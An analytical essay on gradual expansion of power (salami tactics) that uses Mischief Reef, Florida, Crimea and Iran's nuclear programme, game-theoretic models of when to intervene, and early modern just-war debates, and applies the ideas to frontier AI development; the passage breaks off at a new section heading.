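# When Outsiders May Intervene Against a Gradual Build-up of Power, and How to Set the Trigger, from Arms Programmes to Advanced AI

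## The problem of gradual expansion, and the terms used to discuss it

Gradual expansion is growth in power by steps that are each too small to provoke serious resistance. A state can extend its control over territory this way, or work towards a nuclear weapon, and governments now worry that whoever builds advanced AI could do something similar. Outsiders who might want to stop the expansion have little to object to at first, but if they wait until they have stronger grounds, objecting may no longer help.

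Mischief Reef, in the South China Sea, is a well-documented case of gradual expansion. The reef is under water at high tide and lies about 130 nautical miles from the Philippine island of Palawan. In January 1995 fibreglass structures flying the Chinese flag appeared at four places on it. The Philippines protested, and China's foreign minister replied that they were "typhoon shelters" for fishermen. The Permanent Court of Arbitration described what followed in *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). Over the winter of 1998–99 China removed two of the structures and enlarged the other two, adding three-storey buildings on concrete platforms, wharves and a helipad. The Philippines demanded that China dismantle the works, and the minister answered that they were small and still for civilian use. Little more happened until January 2015, when large-scale construction began. By November, on the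 Philippines' estimate, China had made 5.6 million square metres of new land. The Philippines protested again, and China replied, without mentioning fishermen, that anything it built there fell within its sovereignty.

In July 2016, the tribunal ruled that the construction had breached the Philippines' sovereign rights, according to passages of the ruling that Rappler reprinted. The island had already been built by then. It now has a runway, hangars, radar and missile capabilities, according to a Philippine Coast Guard spokesman quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026).

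No single step looked worth a war with China. At the time, the first huts were weak evidence of a larger plan. The tribunal noted that in the two decades before the dredging, the Philippines and other states had also put up modest buildings, wharves and helipads in the area.

The Philippines faces the same judgement today at Scarborough Shoal, an uninhabited atoll that Chinese ships have guarded since 2012. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it spotted eight buoys, antennas and other objects there. The largest was a floating platform that China says is for research. *Occupational Risk* (Sato, 2026) counted 516 ship-days of Chinese coast guard presence at the shoal in 2024 (a ship-day is one ship present for one day), 1,099 in 2025, and 933 in the first half of 2026. The Philippine military chief, Romeo Brawner, promised not to let a small structure grow into an island again (AP, *The Philippines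 protests China’s floating ‘structure’ on the disputed South China Sea*, 2026). The two sides sometimes disagree about whether China has taken a step at all. China reported combat-readiness patrols around the shoal on 29 November 2026, but the Philippine military replied that it had monitored Chinese vessels there that day and seen no such patrol (Daily Tribune, *Philippines Rejects China's Claims of Scarborough Shoal Patrols as Disinformation*, 2026).

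### The general form

Gradual expansion involves two parties. The expanding actor is the state, company or group whose capability or influence is growing. The intervener is the outside party that considers stopping, slowing or constraining that growth, and must decide after each step whether to respond.

Suppose an expansion takes twenty steps, each of which does the intervener 1 unit of harm, and that stopping it would do the intervener 5 units of harm. An intervener that weighs each step separately will never act, and will end up suffering 20 units. It would do better to weigh the whole series, but that requires guessing whether the series will continue. If only one in ten actors that take the first step go on to the last, the expected further harm after step one is about 2 units, and waiting is right. If the chance is above roughly one in four, stopping is right. Much of the argument about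 any real case is therefore about that probability, and an expanding actor has every reason to keep it looking low. Strategists call the deliberate version salami tactics, in which an actor makes a large gain through steps too small to fight over.

Stopping the build-up also becomes harder and more dangerous. Removing four fibreglass huts in 1995 would have meant facing down the eleven Chinese vessels that fishermen reported at the reef, whereas removing a fortified island now would probably mean a war. After some point in such a series, intervention fails or does more harm than it prevents. In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012), then Israel's prime minister, described Iran's nuclear programme in these terms, saying that the relevant question was at what stage "we" could no longer stop Iran from getting the bomb.

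One old reply is that the size of a step does not matter. In *Philippic 3* (trans. J. H. Vince, 1930), the Athenian orator Demosthenes complained that Philip of Macedon had occupied Serrium and Doriscus, two minor places in Thrace, as soon as the two sides had made peace. He imagined his listeners asking why this concerned Athens, and answered that a breach of justice matters as much in a small case as in a great one. This argument has some force where the steps break a rule, as they did at Mischief Reef, but it would justify a protest and hardly a war over two forts. It does not help where every step is lawful, as is often the case when a country enlarges its army or a company trains a bigger AI model. Only the accumulation could justify intervention in such cases, and someone would then have to specify how much is too much.

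### The paradox of the heap

Any attempt to say how much build-up is too much faces a puzzle that philosophers usually credit to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, adding one more will not make the difference. It follows that a million grains do not make a heap, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) lists what such an argument needs: an ordered series, a word that is true of the first member and false of the last, and neighbours so similar that the word seems to fit both or neither.

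"Tolerable" is such a word, and a reef that gains a hut, then a concrete platform, a helipad and an airstrip is a rough example of the series. If the bare reef is tolerable and no single addition makes it intolerable, then the finished base is tolerable too. The argument also works in reverse, which should trouble anyone keen to intervene. If the base is intolerable and removing one small item never makes it tolerable, then the first hut was intolerable too, and every fishing shelter is a target for intervention. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the encyclopedia, describes a version closer to the intervener's daily experience, in which it never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow.

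Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary separates heaps from non-heaps, but that nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that the word "heap" leaves a range of cases unsettled, and count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. On their view, it is true that a heap begins at some number of grains, but it is not true of any particular number that a heap begins there.

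The two views have much the same practical consequence for an intervener. It has to choose a line because it cannot discover one, and wherever it draws the line, someone can fairly ask why it did not wait one more step. Legislatures face the same problem when they set a voting age. People do not become fit to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but a country with no voting age would have to let small children vote or examine every voter. The choice is only partly arbitrary, since a legislature could reasonably defend a voting age of 17 but not one of 45. Some series also contain real breaks, such as a first nuclear test, which are easier to defend as lines than a point in the middle of a steady increase.

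### Thresholds, tripwires and red lines

People use these three words loosely for any line of this kind. They differ in what happens when someone crosses the line.

A threshold is a chosen value on some measure. For example, the law of the sea gives coastal states rights over resources out to 200 nautical miles, although a reef at 199 miles may not differ in any important way from one at 201. Crossing a threshold does not by itself trigger a response. China built on Mischief Reef, which is well inside the Philippine limit, and nothing followed automatically.

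A tripwire combines a threshold, a way of detecting when it is crossed, and a response fixed in advance. For example, under an American law of 1977, described in the White House fact sheet *Glenn Amendment*, set sanctions apply if the president determines that a state outside the recognised nuclear powers has detonated a nuclear device. President Clinton imposed these sanctions on India two days after its May 1998 test, and on Pakistan on 30 May, following its own tests (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). In older military usage, a tripwire is a small force whose loss guarantees a larger response. Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, argues that such forces can deter open war, but that determined attackers still pursue territory by means that do not trigger the larger response.

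The sanctions came quickly but did not last. In October 1998 Congress let the president waive some of them for a year, and it later authorised an indefinite waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. The trigger was also set late in the build-up. President Carter had found as early as 1979 that Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant.

A red line is a limit that the intervener announces to the other side together with a threatened response. In his 2012 speech, Netanyahu drew one on a cartoon of a bomb. He divided the making of a weapon into three stages of uranium enrichment and put the line before Iran completed the second, which he expected it to do by the following spring or summer, according to UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action*. Democracy Now!'s *Netanyahu Draws Red Line on Iran's Nuclear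 Program Before UN General Assembly* described the line he wanted as one that would trigger military action. But no statute bound Israel to attack, and the force of a red line depends on what the other side believes the intervener will choose to do when it is crossed. The categories can overlap, since a government may announce a tripwire as a threat, but a government can easily publicize a red line without setting up the machinery of a tripwire.

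### The range of interventions

Outsiders can respond to a crossed line without using military force. The mildest response is a demand for information. The South China Sea tribunal asked China for any assessment it had made of the environmental effects of its island-building, and China provided none. Inspection goes further because outsiders enter the site and check for themselves, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Sanctions and export limits make the expansion slower or more expensive. A legal order to stop forbids it outright but depends on enforcement; AP noted that China dismissed the tribunal's 2016 ruling as a sham. Covert sabotage damages the programme while the saboteur stays hidden. The standard example is the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Armed attack is the most severe response. It is called preemption when the attacker believes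 the other side is about to attack, and prevention when it expects a danger later.

This ordering is rough, since a broad embargo can hurt far more people than a worm that breaks machines. Still, the justification needed generally rises along the range, mostly because of the harm the intervener does if it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the build-up is dangerous, *B* the net benefit of intervening if it is, and *H* the harm done by intervening if it is not. Intervening is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). If *B* is 99, a request for information that does harm of 1 is justified when *p* is above 1%, while an attack that does harm of 99 requires *p* to be above 50%.

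The formula leaves out reversibility, rights and precedent. A government can lift sanctions, as the United States did, but it cannot undo an air strike. Bombing also overrides rights to life and self-government that many ethicists would not trade for a modest expected gain. And a state that claims a right to bomb on suspicion will find it hard to deny its rivals the same right.

Gradual expansion is difficult to deal with because evidence strong enough to support severe measures tends to arrive when those measures have become hardest to take. At the start, when expansion is easiest to stop, the evidence supports only mild measures, and those may fail. The Philippines protested over Mischief Reef in 1995, 1998 and 2015, but the protests did not stop the expansion there.

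### Terms for AI development

AI capability also grows in steps, with each new model somewhat better than the last. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, using large amounts of data, until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it measures what goes into a model. It is written as a power of ten, so a model trained with 10^26 operations used ten times as many as one trained with 10^25. Capability tests measure what a model can do. Testers set it tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory experiment, and score the results.

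Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It could shorten the time between steps in a gradual expansion, leaving outsiders less time to respond.

The main reason to think that a lead in AI might last, when in most industries rivals catch up, is that better AI may help its developer improve AI faster. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the possibility that a small initial lead compounds into a much larger one. The lead in time widens only if having the better AI makes the leader improve faster than the follower, and if the follower cannot simply copy the results. If both improve by 10% a month, a developer that is three months ahead stays three months ahead.

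If the lead did widen, the leading state might gain what some writers call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest discuss how it might do so through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or very well-designed influence operations, but they stress that this may be impossible. The state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to something short of disaster, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. This serious doubt leaves an intervener in a worse position than the Philippines, which knows what a finished island base looks like.

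Rival governments may act before the doubt is resolved. Patell and Guest argue that a state that feared for its survival might attack to prevent such an advantage, and might risk nuclear war to do so. It might also see a private company's work as part of a government effort. They cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

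## Salami tactics: why each small step goes unanswered

The Philippines protested over Mischief Reef for two decades but did not remove the buildings. Strategists have studied such inaction since the 1960s and offer two main explanations. Any promise to respond leaves some trespasses uncovered, and an expanding actor can commit those one after another. Even when the promise is clear, reversing a small step usually leaves outsiders worse off than tolerating it.

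### How small steps wear down a commitment

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling credited children with inventing salami tactics. A parent forbids a child to go into the water, and the child sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades in, goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is calling him back from the open sea. The parent could have objected at any point, but each time the child was doing almost exactly what the parent had just allowed.

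Commitments between states are vulnerable to small steps because nobody can define them in full detail. A government may swear to defend its border, but it will not go to war over a few drunken soldiers who stumble across it. The commitment does not apply below some level of trespass, and usually neither side knows what that level is. An expanding actor can probe for it by stopping a convoy or sending an aircraft over the line. If the other side reacts strongly, the expanding actor calls the incident an accident. If nothing happens, it repeats the trespass on a larger scale and treats the first one as a precedent.

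In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin by salami tactics. The Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to calm border incidents they had provoked themselves, and then they close the road to the city. At each stage, Western governments have to ask whether this is the invasion they promised to resist. American troops in Europe made the tactic harder to use, because the Soviets would have had to attack in large numbers to overcome them, which would have left no doubt about Soviet intentions.

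Timing also favours the expanding actor. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. Before the expanding actor builds its first hut, the intervener only has to wait, and the expanding actor must decide whether to risk a clash. Once the hut is standing, the intervener has to move first and may have to keep up the pressure until the other side gives way.

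Salami tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba for a long time before it found, in 1962, that there was a limit to what the United States would tolerate. Schelling thought that an intervener unable to draw a clear line might gain from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, so that no trespass looked entirely safe. But random punishment will sometimes hit an honest mistake, and it may start the fight that both sides wanted to avoid. When China extended its air defence zone over the East China Sea in 2013, the United States responded more predictably, according to Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013). It sent military aircraft through the zone, but it also made a small concession by telling American airlines to report their flight plans to China.

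### When the tactic pays

The term "salami tactics" comes from the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s that he had made his rivals cut off parts of their own party "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the term more strictly as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a gain taken unilaterally, which the other side must either accept or start a fight over. The definition assumes a lasting rivalry, in which both sides see a small gain as part of a larger contest. It does not require a master plan, so it also covers an opportunist who takes gains as they become available.

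Maass's formal model has two moves. The expanding state decides whether to carry out a fait accompli, and its rival then decides whether to accept it or retaliate. Let *i* be the influence that changes hands, *x* the further losses that the rival expects if it lets the step pass, *r* the cost of retaliating, and *v* the probability that retaliation reverses the step. The rival accepts when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

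The defender accepts a step when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future losses it could expect to prevent. If the expanding state expects acceptance, it acts whenever its present and future gains exceed its losses from taking the step. If it expects punishment, it may still act, provided that the gains, multiplied by the chance of keeping them, exceed its combined losses from the step and the punishment.

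The tactic is therefore most attractive when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the step is easy to take and hard to reverse, the rival does not fear much further loss, and the expanding state expects more gains later. The expanding state can influence most of these conditions, for example by fortifying what it takes or acting through supposedly private citizens. It can also insist that it wants nothing more, which lowers the rival's estimate of *x*.

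Maass tested the model on two histories, beginning with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. American forces took Mobile in 1813. Another agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized Amelia Island, off the east coast, in March 1812. When Britain protested, Madison disowned Mathews, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, whom the government had sent against the Seminoles, captured every remaining Spanish fort but one, and President Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams then warned the Spanish negotiator that without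 an early settlement Spain would lose Florida before it could cede it. Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida in 1819.

Spain had good reasons to put up with this. Rebellions were breaking up its American empire, the European powers refused it military aid, and Adams was threatening to recognise the rebel republics. It gave up Florida in return for a fixed boundary between the United States and Spanish Mexico. Six years later Adams, by then president, told his envoy in newly independent Mexico to raise the question of moving that boundary.

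The second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. After the five-day war of 2008, the occupying forces in Georgia became known for moving border fences forward at night. In 2014 soldiers in unmarked uniforms took over Crimea while President Putin called them local self-defence groups. The United States ruled out a military response both times. Putin probably expected sanctions in 2014 but went ahead because he valued Crimea more than he feared them and because nobody could easily take it back. Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. In February 2022 it gave up small steps and invaded Ukraine outright.

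Maass chose both cases because they fitted the model, and did not study states that could have used salami tactics but didn't. All five conditions held in Florida, so we cannot tell from that case which mattered most. The two histories are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

### Crises as contests over red lines

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, described a kind of contest in which one side sets red lines and the other looks for gaps in them, so that it can take as much as possible without openly attacking. Scholars of international relations have usually treated a crisis as a test of nerve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight. Altman identified four weaknesses in red lines, all of them kinds of grey area, and used declassified documents on the Berlin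 blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis to show states looking for them.

Altman also collected data on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds targeted a geographical grey area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Maass reports Altman's later finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat.

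These numbers support the view that small seizures are an ordinary way of expanding. But to judge the two-thirds figure, we would need to know what share of all the places a state might seize are grey areas. The nine-to-one ratio compares territorial gains, so it doesn't show how often attempts fail. Even so, the lesson for interveners is that an expanding actor may fully believe a threat and look for something it does not cover.

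Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, contrasted North Korea's repeated small attacks on the South with Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a single decisive fait accompli. Egypt's president, Nasser, probably did not intend to provoke the Israeli invasion that followed. An expanding actor that takes smaller steps can hope to avoid such a response.

### A ten-step example

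Suppose an expansion has ten steps, and the intervener loses 4 from each. Intervening at any point means losing 10, but it cancels the current step and all later ones. As before, no single step is worth stopping on its own, though the intervener loses 40 over all ten.

Let *q* be the probability that the rest of the series will follow if the intervener lets the current step pass. Acting at step one saves the 4 from that step and, with probability *q*, the 36 from the other nine. Acting is therefore worthwhile when 4 + 36*q* > 10, which means *q* > 1/6. This is Maass's inequality reversed, with *r* = 10, *v* = 1, *i* = 4 and *x* = 36*q*.

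The longer an intervener waits, the higher *q* must be for acting to be worthwhile. At step five, five later steps remain, worth 20, and *q* must be above 0.30. At step eight the threshold is 0.75. At step nine acting is never worthwhile, even if the intervener is certain that the last step is coming, because only 8 is left to save. An intervener can therefore calculate correctly at every step and still lose the whole 40. At first it is too unsure that the series will continue, and by the time it is sure, too little is left to protect. Completed steps may themselves raise *q*, but this helps only if *q* rises faster than the threshold.

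Intervention is even harder to justify when it might fail. If it has only an even chance of stopping the series, half the expected saving has to exceed 10. The threshold at step one is then 0.44, and from step six onwards intervening is never worthwhile.

The result reverses if the last step brings a decisive advantage. Suppose the intervener loses 100 from step ten instead of 4, with everything else unchanged. The table gives the value of *q* above which acting is better than never acting.

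| Step at which the intervener acts | Every step costs 4 | Every step costs 4, and stopping works half the time | Step ten costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.75 | never pays | 0.058 |
| 9 | never pays | never pays | 0.060 |
| 10 | never pays | never pays | always pays |

When the last step is decisive, a small chance of continuation justifies acting at any stage, but waiting may be better than acting at once. Suppose that *q* is 0.10. The intervener loses 10 by stopping the series at step one, but only 8.2 on average by letting nine steps pass and then stopping the tenth, because nine times out of ten the expansion ends by itself. Waiting is therefore better if the intervener can rely on being able to stop the tenth step. If it has more than a one-in-five chance of missing that step and losing 100, acting at once is better.

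The case for intervening early to prevent a decisive advantage depends heavily on whether outsiders would recognise the last step in time and could still stop it without unacceptable losses.

### Why fast shifts in power can cause war

The ten-step example leaves out bargaining. Since war destroys things that both sides want, some division of the stakes ought to leave both better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions. States may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later.

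Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the second reason into a general condition. In his model, two states share benefits worth 1 in every period. They value next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what each state could secure by fighting at time *t*, and state 1 is the rising state.

To prevent an attack, state 1 must offer state 2 at least *M*₂(*t*). The most it can hand over immediately is the whole of this period's benefits, worth 1. It can also promise a share of later benefits, but nobody will believe a promise to live on less than *M*₁(*t* + 1), because by then it could get that much by fighting. Its best believable offer is 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)]. If *M*₂(*t*) is larger than that, state 2 fights. Rearranging gives Powell's inequality:

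δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side measures the combined losses the two states avoid by not fighting. When the shift is larger than those losses, no believable bargain can keep the peace.

Suppose war destroys 20% of the benefits, both states discount the future by 10% a period, and the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 30% to 70% next period. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of keeping the remaining 80% of the benefits, an average of 56% a period. If it waits, the rising state can insist on 56% for itself, leaving 44%. Even if the declining state keeps everything in the first period, its discounted average is only about 50%, so it attacks. Both would do better if the rising state could commit to leaving its rival 60% in every period, but it cannot.

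If the same shift is spread evenly over twenty periods, the declining state can concede a little each time, just enough to keep its rival from fighting, and still average at least 0.63. It prefers this to war at every point. This is why slow shifts in power tend to lead to repeated concessions.

Whether a rise in power counts as slow depends on how patient the states are. If they discount the future by only 1% a period, the declining state would average at most 0.54 even if it kept everything throughout the twenty periods, so it would attack at the start. It would do so even though Powell's inequality does not hold in any single period, because the inequality is sufficient for war but not necessary. A government that plans for the very long term may therefore find a gradual rise almost as alarming as a sudden one.

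Better information does not necessarily prevent this kind of war. Powell reads British and French concessions in the 1930s partly as an attempt to find out what would satisfy Hitler. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the senior British diplomat Alexander Cadogan thought this might be a first step towards expansion eastwards, but said it was not necessarily so. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more confident that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to concede. Britain knew more about Hitler's aims when it went to war over Poland than when it made those concessions.

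### When each gain makes the next one easier

In preventive-war models, the rising state usually grows stronger for internal reasons, such as faster economic growth, but with salami tactics the gains themselves may add to its power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states dividing territory when the territory each holds affects its chance of winning a war. In each period, state 1 announces a new division as a fait accompli, and state 2 either accepts it or fights.

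Fearon proved that if small transfers of territory cause only small changes in the military odds, state 2 does not fight at the outset, even though each loss weakens it for the next round. State 1 can always find a transfer small enough for state 2 to accept, and because war is destructive, state 1 would rather take that territory than fight.

In the simplest version of the model, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. State 1 takes a slice of size *c*(1 − δ)² in every period, where *c* is the cost of war to state 2 and δ is the discount factor. If *c* equals two periods' benefits from the whole territory and the states discount by 10% a period, each slice is 2% of the total. If state 2 starts with half of the territory, it disappears after 25 periods. If territory had no effect on military strength, state 1 would take 20% at once and then stop. State 2 resists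 each slice more strongly when it knows that losing territory will weaken it, but in this example it eventually loses far more than it would if territory had no such effect.

Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a small gain in territory brings a large gain in fighting strength, a state that starts with a clear advantage ends up with nearly everything. If the effect is weaker, a state that has lost territory can still fight effectively, and the two settle on a roughly equal division. Fearon showed that the bargaining procedure has little effect on these patterns.

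War becomes possible again if one small piece of territory brings a jump in power. The Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel, are a standard example. The state holding the piece may fight rather than give it up, because it cannot trust its rival's promise not to exploit the new advantage. Powell found that the size of jump needed depends on who holds the bargaining power. If the side content with the present division makes the offers, the jump has to be large. For example, if both states are patient and war would destroy 20% of the benefits, the piece would have to raise the rival's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

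A decisive tenth step is a jump of this kind, so the theory suggests that war is most likely just before it. But these models assume that both sides know where the jump is. If the intervener does not know, it may attack much too early or keep conceding until its rival has gained the advantage.

### Whether slow concession is a failure

In Fearon's model, the conceding state does at least as well at each stage by giving way as it would by fighting, and both sides avoid the destruction of a war. By this standard, Spain's surrender of Florida was reasonable, since Spain had little prospect of holding the territory and might have lost the rest of its empire sooner by trying. But this standard covers only the two governments and leaves out the Seminoles, whom Jackson's army had invaded Florida to fight.

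Doing as well as one would in a war is also a low standard. In the model, State 1 makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, so it keeps everything the two sides gain by avoiding war. An intervener may get better terms if it makes the next step harder in advance. Maass recommends fortifying likely targets and preparing penalties short of war, so that the expanding state has to decide whether to escalate. He concedes that states often neglect these measures because the places at risk matter little to them, which is also why an expanding state picks those places.

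Powell showed that a state that can deter an attack may still prefer war to peace if it expects deterrence to cost more over the long run than fighting would. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The United States kept paying for deterrence until the end of the Cold War without either result, which is some reason to discount such fears when they are used to justify striking first.

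Conceding slowly is therefore a reasonable way to keep the peace when the losses are limited and the conceding side stays strong enough to refuse the next demand. It is much harder to defend when the rising power's gains compound. The intervener then ends up with very little, and if it is unsure whether a jump in the other side's power lies ahead, it may not realise when it has lost its last good chance to resist.

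### Limited attacks as a substitute for war

An intervener can also try to slow a rival's rise through low-level conflict that stops short of full war, which the political scientist Peter Schram calls hassling. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges is an example, and rival states might sabotage AI projects for similar reasons. *Hassling* (Schram, 2021) presents such operations as a way for states to avoid a preventive war, although many scholars regard them as destabilising.

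In the earlier example, the declining state attacked because its rival's chance of winning was about to jump from 30% to 70%. Suppose that raids can keep that chance from rising above 50%. Before counting what it loses by raiding, the declining state can then average 0.64 a period without a full war, compared with 0.56 from fighting one. It will choose the raids if they reduce its payoff by less than 0.08 a period. The rising state loses part of its growth, but before counting the damage from the raids it can expect about 0.36 a period, compared with 0.24 from a war.

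Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, offered another reason why states put up with hassling, meaning minor clashes that cost money and settle nothing. Both sides would gain by ending the clashes for good, but they recognise that complete calm might lead to a preventive war, because the rising state cannot make concessions that would reassure its rival. Continued hassling commits them to an arrangement in which a preventive war would be less rewarding.

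Hassling can still be risky. The expected gain from a limited attack depends on the attack staying limited, but the target may see a raid as the start of something larger. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) models a state that chooses how fast to rise without knowing how good its rival is at hassling. In that model, better tools for hassling can undermine deterrence and leave the state that has them worse off. One possible reason is that a rival equipped for raids seems less likely to go to war, so a faster rise looks less risky.

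The benefits of a full preventive war are also uncertain. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem of promises that cannot be believed. If the defeated state survives and starts to grow again, its promises will be no easier to believe than before. Hassling has the same weakness, since the intervener may have to continue for as long as its rival keeps trying to grow.

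Gradual pressure can work without any attack. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied policy, and France had announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. In Schelling's account, President Truman responded by telling General de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on those supplies and gave way.

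## When growing power alone justifies intervention

A state may gain by attacking a rising rival and still have no right to do so. Truman was entitled to withhold American supplies from the French army, but force is much harder to justify against a neighbour that has attacked nobody and broken no rule, yet is becoming strong enough to do great harm later. Such an attack would be preventive, because the danger is still distant. European writers argued about this case between the 1590s and the 1750s, and their books contain most of the positions people take today.

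### The dispute over just fear

The older view came from theologians such as Francisco de Vitoria, an early sixteenth-century Spanish Dominican, who held that only an injury already done could justify a war. They saw war as something like carrying out a court's sentence, and a court cannot punish anyone for a crime he may commit later.

Alberico Gentili, an Italian lawyer teaching at Oxford, rejected this view in *On the Law of War* (1598). He argued that a state that feared attack could strike first if that was safer than waiting. He thought no general rule could separate reasonable fears from unreasonable ones, because people were entitled to decide for themselves what to fear. But he did recommend opposing powerful and ambitious princes early, since it was easier to keep them from growing too strong than to find a remedy afterwards. He had Spain and the Ottoman Turks in mind, and accused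 both of plotting universal dominion. His theory suited England, which was at war with Spain at the time.

Bacon, in *Essays of Francis Bacon*, also dismissed the demand for a prior injury, calling "a just fear of an imminent danger" a lawful cause of war even if nobody had yet struck a blow. He was discussing how rulers keep their neighbours from growing too strong, and one of his examples was a league of Italian princes, so his standard is less cautious than the word "imminent" suggests.

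The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took the opposite side in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he required the danger to be immediate. He allowed a little latitude, so a person could strike first at an assailant who was seizing a weapon with the evident intention of killing him. But a man who discovered a plot to poison him had no right to kill the plotter, because he would normally have time to turn to the courts. Grotius said that going to war to weaken a growing neighbour might be expedient but could never be just. He held that nobody can have complete security, and that a state should meet uncertain fears by trusting in divine providence and taking precautions, which could include arming itself.

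Elsewhere in the book, Grotius set a standard of proof that required a state to know "with a moral Certainty" that its neighbour had both sufficient forces and a full intention to injure it (passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*). According to McMahan's *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007), he made one exception, letting a state forestall distant threats as part of punishing a crime that the other side had already begun. A country that had suffered aggression could therefore disarm the aggressor to prevent future attacks, but it could not have gone to war for that reason alone.

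The Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel, in *Of War*, the third book of his *Law of Nations* (1758), accepted that growth alone gave nobody a right to attack. He reasoned that a state that grows through good government or inheritance does others no wrong, and that power is a threat only when someone has the will to use it. But he also thought that dominant states almost always oppressed their neighbours when they could do so safely. If a state that had shown injustice, greed or ambition was about to become much stronger, its neighbours could demand securities (guarantees of good conduct), and they could use force if it hesitated to give them.

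Vattel wrote that the right to act against a danger varied with both its probability and "the greatness of the evil threatened". A state facing a slight loss should wait until it was certain of the danger, while a state facing ruin could act on a reasonable presumption. Similarly, a traveller who sees a stranger level a musket at him in a forest does not have to wait for the man to fire to be sure of his intentions.

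Vattel's main example is a warning about such presumptions. Charles II of Spain died in 1700 and left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Vattel thought that the rest of Europe would have been right to fight if Charles had chosen Louis himself, whose ambition nobody doubted. The other powers distrusted Louis so much that they fought to keep out the grandson too. He took the throne anyway, and Vattel concluded that their policy had been too suspicious. (The peace of 1713 did oblige the new king to give up his claim to the French throne, so the war may have achieved something.)

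Vattel doubted that any state had ever become much more powerful without giving others just cause for complaint, and he advised other states to join forces at the first small injustice. This advice would have suited the Philippines at Mischief Reef. If a state grew fast but behaved well, he recommended that others respond only with alliances and trade preferences, which he thought were always lawful.

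### From fear to imminence

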